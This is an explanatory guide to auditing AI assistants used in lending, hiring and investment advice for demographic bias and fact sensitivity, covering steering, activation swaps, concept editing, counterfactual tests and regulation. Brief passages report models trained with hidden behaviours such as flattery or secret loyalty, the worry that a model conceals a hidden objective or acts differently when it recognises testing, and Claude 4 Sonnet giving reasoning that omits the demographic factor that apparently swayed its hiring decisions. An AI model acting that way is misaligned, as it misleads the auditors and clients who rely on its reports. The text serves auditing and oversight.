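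Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the one-sided result as a directional bias that output tests can't reveal. Alternatively, the denied applications may have been further from the decision boundary. An applicant with a very low credit score might stay denied after a push that would get a borderline applicant approved. Measuring how far the push moved the model's confidence in each group, rather than counting reversed decisions, would help distinguish these explanations.

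Sparse autoencoders at four layers revealed no race feature, and the features that differed most between the two groups had no racial meaning. The model may spread information about race across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it.

The researchers repeated the main tests on two other models. Both treated the groups alike in their decisions but showed growing internal differences. In Qwen2.5 14B, the asymmetry ran the other way, with steering affecting the Black-name applications most. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had any effect, the model gave less than half its probability to the two permitted answers, so the researchers rightly treated the output as incoherent. A bank therefore can't assume that a result from one model applies to another.

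### What could sway a decision and what does

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that output audits are not enough and that regulators could require vendors to run steering tests too. They also report that adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning could make the model's decisions unequal.

The main objection is that a large artificial push can sway a decision even if the feature has little effect in ordinary use. At a strength of 40, the push was about 40% as large as the activations themselves, while the difference that the names produced was about 1% as large. Suppose an application has log-odds of approval of 2, and a push of 40 times the natural difference lowers this to 0, where approval and denial are equally likely. If the effect is proportional, the natural difference lowers the log-odds by only 0.05, which reduces the probability of approval from 88.1% to 87.5%. The effect may not be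 proportional, but the experiment didn't test a push of the natural size. Its weakest push was five times as large.

A swap would measure that directly:

1. Run a white-name application and its Black-name twin, and save the activations at the last token in layer 24.
2. Run the white-name application again, but insert the twin's activations at that point without enlarging them.
3. Record the change in the log-odds of approval.
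4. Repeat with a twin that has a different white name, as a placebo, and with a matched paraphrase.
5. Do all this for every pair and in both directions, using the lender's real prompt.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends this kind of swap as a reference for other internal tests. It involves no training and no choice of strength, so any effect comes from information the model computed. The auditor should swap one position at a time, since swapping a whole layer at every position reproduces the twin's answer.

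If the swaps barely changed the log-odds, the objection would be right about those prompts, at least for the point tested. If they changed the log-odds substantially even though approval rates were equal, something elsewhere in the model would have to be cancelling the effect. Tripathy and Buckmann's concern would then be well founded, because a new prompt might disrupt that cancellation and make outcomes unequal.

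Tanyel and Ayvaz also show why a bigger effect isn't always better evidence. Some methods train a direction to change the answer as much as possible. For a film review, one such direction moved a small model's answer three times as far as swapping the entire final state did. The effects of separate parts of the state approximately add up, so if one part moves the answer by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the other parts must move it back by about 2, as they would in ordinary use.

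An unnatural change can even affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. One unit carries the input to the output. A second unit has no effect on the output, and a third is connected to the output but stays inactive. A swap along the combined direction of the second and third units can activate the third and change the output exactly as the first unit would. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that the network normally uses that direction.

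Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods for changing a model's activations often push them outside their natural range. This may do no harm, or it may activate a hidden route that the model doesn't normally use. Whether that matters depends on the claim being tested. An auditor who wants to explain last week's mortgage decisions cares which route the change takes, but a security tester who wants to know whether an attacker could control the model may not.

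In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four models to test ways of detecting the problem. The distance between altered and natural activations was a poor guide. A better test restricted later units to the range they normally have when the model gives that answer, then checked whether the effect survived. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard changes appeared to depend on out-of-range activity.

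That is encouraging, but when the planted routes kept each unit within its normal range, the test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used them. Liu and Chen also added average differences at no more than five times their natural size, so their result is weak evidence about a strength of 40.

### Hiring gaps that appeared in realistic prompts

A model can pass a simple name test and still treat groups differently in practice. Karvonen and Marks give better evidence of this than the mortgage experiment does, because they measured the difference in treatment in the model's ordinary output.

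Researchers gave models real résumés for IT jobs, changing only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With short, simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details such as the employer's name, the job's location and text from the employer's careers page. With material from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

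Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who looked only for bias in the direction that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers would have missed these gaps. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused them, but they persisted after that language was deleted.

Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before making a recommendation removed the racial gap under the Meta prompt. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

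In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, and its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her technical skills would transfer from government work. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because most of his experience was in government and the military. Some of the 63 flips could be random variation between runs of the same prompt, but that wouldn't favour one group by 10 percentage points.

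These results support Tripathy and Buckmann's warning against relying on a simple output test. But Karvonen and Marks found the gaps with a better output test, so the results don't show that every output test is insufficient.

### Resetting race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps from four open-weight models by affine concept editing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial scenarios in which the person's race or gender varies.
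2. At each layer, calculate the difference of means between the groups.
3. Divide each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, so that naturally variable entries don't dominate. Scale the result to a length of 1 to get the direction u.
4. Calculate the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u.
5. While the model reads a résumé, reset its activations to b along both the race and gender directions, at every token and every layer.

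After this change, the hiring gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

The directions came from artificial scenarios, yet they worked on real résumés. When the résumés gave no names, the directions also reduced the gap between those that mentioned Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. This suggests that the directions represented something broader than particular names. Ahsan and Wallace had less success in their hospital study when they switched off individual race features. Karvonen and Marks changed a whole direction in every layer, which may explain the difference, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

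A simpler approach gave weaker results in lending. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, added a vector that counteracted race in simulated loan decisions by models from 2024. The vector reduced the racial gaps by 33% on average and by 70% at most.

To measure the cost to general ability, Karvonen and Marks gave the edited models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also compared the share of candidates recommended for interview in the realistic setting:

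| Model | Change in exam score | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Removing the directions completely, instead of resetting them, had worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

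The researchers attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. That is plausible for Mistral, where the edit may have removed a preference that had raised the rate for some groups. But it can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Even if the edit had raised every candidate to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only about half the racial gap plus half the gender gap, which is at most 12 points because neither gap was above 12. The edit probably changed something else that affected how readily the model recommended interviews.

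### What else a reset can remove

Resetting a direction removes the difference the model normally has along it, which tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on that direction. Steering instead adds information to test whether the recommendation can change. If the gap between the recommendations for Karen and Kevin closes after a gender reset but not after resets of random directions, the gap depended on the gender direction.

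A gap that remains after the reset is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information in other directions or the cause may lie elsewhere. A reset can also be informative when there is no overall gap. In the mortgage experiment, it would show whether the 22 pairs with different decisions then received the same decision, and whether approval rates had been equal only because opposing effects cancelled out.

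The direction may also contain facts that should affect the recommendation. The women surveyed by Choukhmane and colleagues mentioned debt more often than the men. An auditor who built a gender direction by averaging their messages could remove some of the model's information about debt along with gender. Building the direction from pairs of messages that differ only in the name avoids this, but the model may still use overlapping activations for gender and for something relevant. The college test has a similar ambiguity, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, because a college's name also conveys prestige and location.

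The bank can look for this damage by repeating the directional tests after the reset. Here are invented results for two possible gender directions:

| | No change | Direction from matched names | Direction from clients' messages | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kevin's stock allocation minus Karen's | 4 points | 0 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Fall when the horizon is cut to 2 years | 18 points | 18 points | 17 points | 18 points |
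| Fall when debt rises to $150,000 | 6 points | 6 points | 1 point | 6 points |
| Average stock allocation | 52% | 52% | 57% | 52% |

Both gender directions close the gap, so a test that changes only names would not distinguish them. But editing the direction from clients' messages also makes the assistant's allocation barely respond to a $120,000 increase in debt. The bank's specification requires only that the allocation not rise when debt does, so the edited assistant would still meet that requirement. The auditor needs to compare how much the allocation changes with each fact before and after the edit.

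In medicine, resetting the model's internal feature for the patient's sex in every decision could remove differences that should exist, such as in the choice of drugs that can harm a fetus.

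## Running the audit on a deployed system and acting on the result

A bank that rents its model can still run most of the audit, because the tests of wording and facts need only prompts and answers. It can't steer or reset internal features, because that requires access to the model's parameters.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
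| Chat window only | Try a few dozen counterfactual pairs by hand | Too few repeats, and no control over settings |
| Provider's interface, text only | Run every behavioural test at full scale | Small shifts in probability need many repeats |
| The same, with output probabilities | Detect shifts too small to change the answer | Usually covers only the most likely tokens |
| Open weights | Add probes, swaps, steering and resets | Results apply only to that model |
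| Supplier runs internal tests on request | Get internal evidence about a closed model | The bank has to trust the supplier's work |

Output probabilities are less useful when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled on a number before the model writes its answer, so "60" can have a probability near 100% in every run that ends at 60%, even if other runs end at 50%. The auditor still has to repeat the prompt and count the answers.

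In 2025, OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the top 20 tokens for some models, while Anthropic's returned none. What a provider returns can change with each new model, so the auditor should send a trial request to the exact version the bank uses. Ready-made tools for reading a model's internal features, such as the sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire trained for Llama 3.3 70B, are mostly available for open-weight models.

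Even with open weights, tools that read or change a model's activations don't always improve an audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. A tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%, and no activation tool did as well. The investigator didn't know what it was looking for, whereas a bank's auditor usually knows which facts to test, so the tools could rank differently for a bank.

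The same experiment shows why auditors can't certify a closed model by testing an open-weight stand-in. All 56 versions came from the same base model, yet whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained each version. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with one kind of training and made almost no difference with another. If results don't carry over between versions of one model, a clean result on Llama is weak evidence about a commercial model with different training data. Auditors can still use a stand-in to help choose which counterfactual pairs to send to the closed model.

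If the bank asks its supplier to run internal tests, the bank should provide the counterfactual pairs and set the pass mark. As a further safeguard, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that an independent body set minimum standards before the test. A verifier would then rerun the supplier's code in a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's parameters secret, and publish the result even if it couldn't reproduce the supplier's findings. They think simpler tests of this kind are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

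### A working schedule

One audit before launch is not enough, because the model, its instructions and its documents all change over time. A bank might adopt this schedule:

| When | What to run | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | All wording and fact tests, with planted controls | 12,000 |
| After any change to the model, instructions, documents or tools | The same tests, on some of the old clients and some new ones | 12,000 |
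| Every week | A fixed set of 50 clients, four prompts each, five repeats | 1,000 |
| Every quarter | Edited copies of real conversations | Depends on traffic |

The weekly run is meant to catch unannounced changes. The bank compares the results with those from launch, and runs the full audit if they differ by more than the normal variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. It should also keep some test clients hidden from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the assistant to pass.

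The calls are cheap. *Same Person, Different Advice* reports that the 47,264 calls in its main audit cost about $98, or 0.2 cents each. At that price, 12,000 calls cost about $25 and the weekly run about $2. That audit used short prompts, though, and with 100 times as much text in each, the 12,000 calls could cost around $2,500. Staff time will often cost more. If two people each review 100 flagged cases at five minutes per case, they need about 17 hours in total.

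An auditor who tests on real conversations should protect the clients by removing names and account numbers, keeping the copies inside systems already approved for client data, and setting a date for deleting them. The audit's logs need the same care because they contain the client's circumstances and the advice. Using a second company's model to write paraphrases or grade answers would send the data to another supplier. FINRA's advice on vendors, as summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2026), includes contracts that prohibit putting sensitive data into open-source AI tools.

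### Sample sizes and pass marks

More clients make the estimate more precise, but with diminishing returns. When *Same Person, Different Advice* tested 100 households, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing ran from 8.8 to 14.9 points. With 800 households, it ran from 9.5 to 11.6. Eight times as many households narrowed the interval by a factor of about three, close to the expected √8 ≈ 2.8. Repeating each prompt more often reduces the noise in each client's result but doesn't make up for having too few clients.

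Many of the bank's requirements apply to each client separately, so the bank also has to decide what share of clients must meet them. If a share p of n clients meets a requirement, the lower end of the 95% interval for the true share is approximately

[p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. To put this lower limit above 90%, an assistant would have to meet the requirement for 96 of 100 clients, or for 281 of 300. A bank that tests fewer clients therefore needs a better result from them.

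The bank should fix these pass marks before it sees any results. In the experiment on clarifying questions, the researchers had required that asking the question change the advice by less than 3 points for clients whose answers hadn't changed. Six of the seven models passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed with a change of 2.8 points because its 90% interval, 2.1 to 3.5, extended above the limit. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the 2.8 could easily have called it a pass.

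### A pass on wording and a fail on facts

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 300 invented clients. All have a 12-year horizon and a moderate risk tolerance, but their ages, incomes, savings and debts vary. The auditor sends four versions of each file, ten times each, for a total of 12,000 calls, and averages the recommended stock allocation for each version. Compliance staff have already decided that the lower limit for each requirement must be above 90%.

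| Requirement for each client | Clients who met it | 95% interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A matched paraphrase moves the allocation by less than 5 points | 291 (97%) | 94 to 98% | Pass |
| Cutting the horizon to 2 years lowers it by at least 10 points | 222 (74%) | 69 to 79% | Fail |
| A confirmed change from moderate to conservative lowers it by at least 10 points | 285 (95%) | 92 to 97% | Pass |

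The vendor objects that the shorter horizon lowered the allocation by 16 points on average, more than the 10 required. But that average combines 222 clients whose allocations fell by 21 points with 78 whose allocations fell by only 2. Those 78 could lose money they will need in two years. The assistant's recommendations stay steady when the wording changes, but that doesn't protect these clients, so the bank delays the launch.

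Staff then read the 78 cases and find that 70 of them had long fund documents attached. This suggests that the horizon has less influence in long prompts, so the bank adds a short block listing the client's horizon, savings and any planned withdrawals just before the request for a portfolio. In a retest on 300 new clients, 282 (94%) meet the horizon requirement and 288 (96%) meet the wording requirement. But only 249 (83%) meet the risk tolerance requirement, which the assistant had passed before. The block left out risk tolerance, and the assistant now gives it less weight.

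If the bank had retested only the horizon, it would have launched an assistant with a new fault. Every fix needs a full retest, including the facts that passed last time. After adding risk tolerance to the block, the bank should test with new clients again and count the attempts. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of passing any one of these tests, but about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts.

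### Human review and the record

Staff should review cases where the allocation moved the wrong way, changed by an unusually large amount, or couldn't be extracted from the reply. They should also read a random sample of the cases that passed, in case the scoring rules missed something.

General quality ratings are a poor tool for this. In *Money talks* (2025), Ahmed, Almond and colleagues at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had staff score definitions of financial terms written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Several reviewers said they found it hard to score consistently, even on this fairly simple task. A bank's reviewers will probably agree more on narrow questions, such as "Did the paraphrase keep every fact?" and "Would you let this client hold this portfolio?" Two reviewers should answer separately, without knowing which version of the prompt they are reading.

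The record should let someone else repeat the audit. It needs the specification and its date, every prompt and reply, the model version and settings, the system prompt, the documents and tools available, the scoring rules, the reviewers' answers and the name of the person who approved the result. It should also include runs that went wrong, because a bank that deletes them can't later show that it discarded them for a good reason. *Same Person, Different Advice* discloses 7,182 requests that the researchers discarded because a data file stored ratings of 0 to 10 as 1 to 11, which made every client look one point bolder. The researchers still released the faulty run.

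### Choosing a fix

The right remedy depends on where the failure arises. If clients' messages omit facts or state them vaguely, the bank can replace the free-text box with a form. This gives the model the same layout for every client and removes much of the variation in wording. A form also loses details clients would have volunteered, so it should keep a box for anything else. If an answer has changed since last time, a clarifying question works better than a warning about unreliable answers. If the model can state a fact but doesn't use it, restating the fact beside the decision may help.

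For the most serious errors, the bank can take part of the decision away from the model. Its software could set aside the $100,000 for the house and give the model only the remaining $140,000, or cap stocks at 30% for anyone who needs the money within three years. These rules work the same way however the client writes. But a cap treats a client with 35 months left very differently from one with 37, and it works only if the software identifies the client's time horizon correctly. A cap can also hide a fault in the model, so the auditor should also test the assistant without it to see how often its recommendations would exceed the limit.

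### Training the model to ignore irrelevant details

A bank with an open-weight model, or a supplier willing to do it, can also train the fault away. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for giving Karen and Kevin different advice if both answers look reasonable. Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for how well the answers to related prompts fit together. In simplified form, training would maximise

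performance on ordinary tasks + λ × consistency across related prompts

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The first term keeps the model from simply recommending the same portfolio to everybody. For the bank, the consistency score could also cover facts, with a penalty whenever a shorter horizon fails to lower the stock allocation by 10 points. Pres and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user, so the approach can backfire.

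Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried this kind of training for race and gender. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair according to whether the demographic detail should affect the answer. They trained for consistency only on pairs where the detail should not affect the answer, and tested separately on the other pairs.

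Their first option, making the model predict the same words for both prompts, penalises harmless differences such as "he" and "she". Comparing the quality of the answers avoids that problem, but quality scores come from a second model, called a reward model, which can be biased too. The one they used gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. They therefore also developed a method that swaps the gendered words in each answer and scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. These invented averages show how it works:

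| | Scored under the woman's prompt | Scored under the man's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers written for the woman | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Answers written for the man | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Comparing each set under its own prompt gives a gap of 2.0 (6.0 against 8.0). Under the same prompt, the gaps are only 1.0 and 0.8, and the rest comes from the reward model's preference for the man's prompt. Training then tries to reduce

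½ × 1.0² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.82

Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups without lowering overall answer quality, and that the models still adapted when the demographic detail was relevant. Standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

However, two answers can be equally good and still give different advice. A reward model might give the same score to a well-explained portfolio with 40% in stocks for Karen and an equally well-explained one with 60% for Kevin, so this training would have no gap in scores to close. The pairs also covered only race and gender, so they can't show whether a model trained this way still responds properly to a client's horizon or debt. The bank would have to run its own fact tests before and after training.

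### What regulators require or expect

American bank regulators don't currently prescribe tests of this kind. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of statistical and financial models. The new guidance, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they would seek comments on banks' use of AI.

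The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. (The title is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order.) The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

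*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But the framework indicates what examiners may look at, including whether banks reassess after material changes and monitor rare but harmful errors as well as average performance. A bank that already tests after every change and reads its worst cases would have useful evidence to show examiners.

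State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that these agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. In September, the OCC listed proposed guidance on third-party risk, which could affect what banks ask of their AI suppliers.

FINRA gives brokers more specific advice. Its latest annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, covers the testing and monitoring of generative AI and, for the first time, the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Goodwin's summary lists testing for reliability and accuracy before use, then monitoring prompts and answers. Plyler (2025), a lawyer at Covington, adds that FINRA's record-keeping rules apply to what chatbots write for clients. None of these summaries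 mentions counterfactual pairs, but a paraphrase test is a direct way to measure reliability, and the suitability rules already require brokers to consider the client's facts.

Britain's FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, lists assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants as high-risk uses, but not investment advice. Systems for high-risk uses must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses, so a lender should check the amended text for the date that applies. Seth and Sankarapu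 point out that the Act calls for human overseers to interpret a system's output correctly but doesn't specify how to verify that they can.

### Can behavioural tests support the claims?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators increasingly want assurances that behavioural tests can't provide, such as the absence of a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one, however many such tests are run. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want suppliers to provide evidence from inside the model as well.

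They exempt claims about bias and robustness within stated limits, for which they consider behavioural tests sufficient. Most of the bank's specification falls into this group. The exemption assumes that the assistant behaves the same in the audit as with clients, which may not be true if the model recognises that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations makes that recognition less likely but can't rule it out.

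One reply to Seth and Sankarapu's broader argument is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests that can't rule out every fault, and regulators there accept a well-supported estimate of the risk. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what these products can do, whereas nobody knows of comparable limits for advanced AI.

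A more damaging objection, which they consider the strongest, is that internal evidence may be just as fragile. A probe can find a concept that the model doesn't use, and steering can produce effects that never occur naturally. They propose requiring agreement among a probe, an activation swap, and a comparison of the model before and after training. That would help if the three methods failed for different reasons. But if an auditor built all three from the same flawed prompts, such as messages in which women mention debt more often than men, the methods could agree and still be wrong.

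In *AuditBench*, prompting was the best way to find hidden behaviours, even in models trained not to confess them, so behavioural tests can uncover more than Seth and Sankarapu's argument might suggest. But the best prompting tools largely lost their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit, and failing to find a hidden behaviour in such a model doesn't show that it has none.

The bank can avoid much of this dispute by signing only statements that the audit supports. After the first audit of 300 clients, it could state that a matched paraphrase moved the stock allocation by 5 points or more for 3% of them, with an upper limit of about 6%. The audit would not support a statement that the assistant "does not consider gender", because that is a claim about the model's internal workings, and the audit tested only its recommendations.
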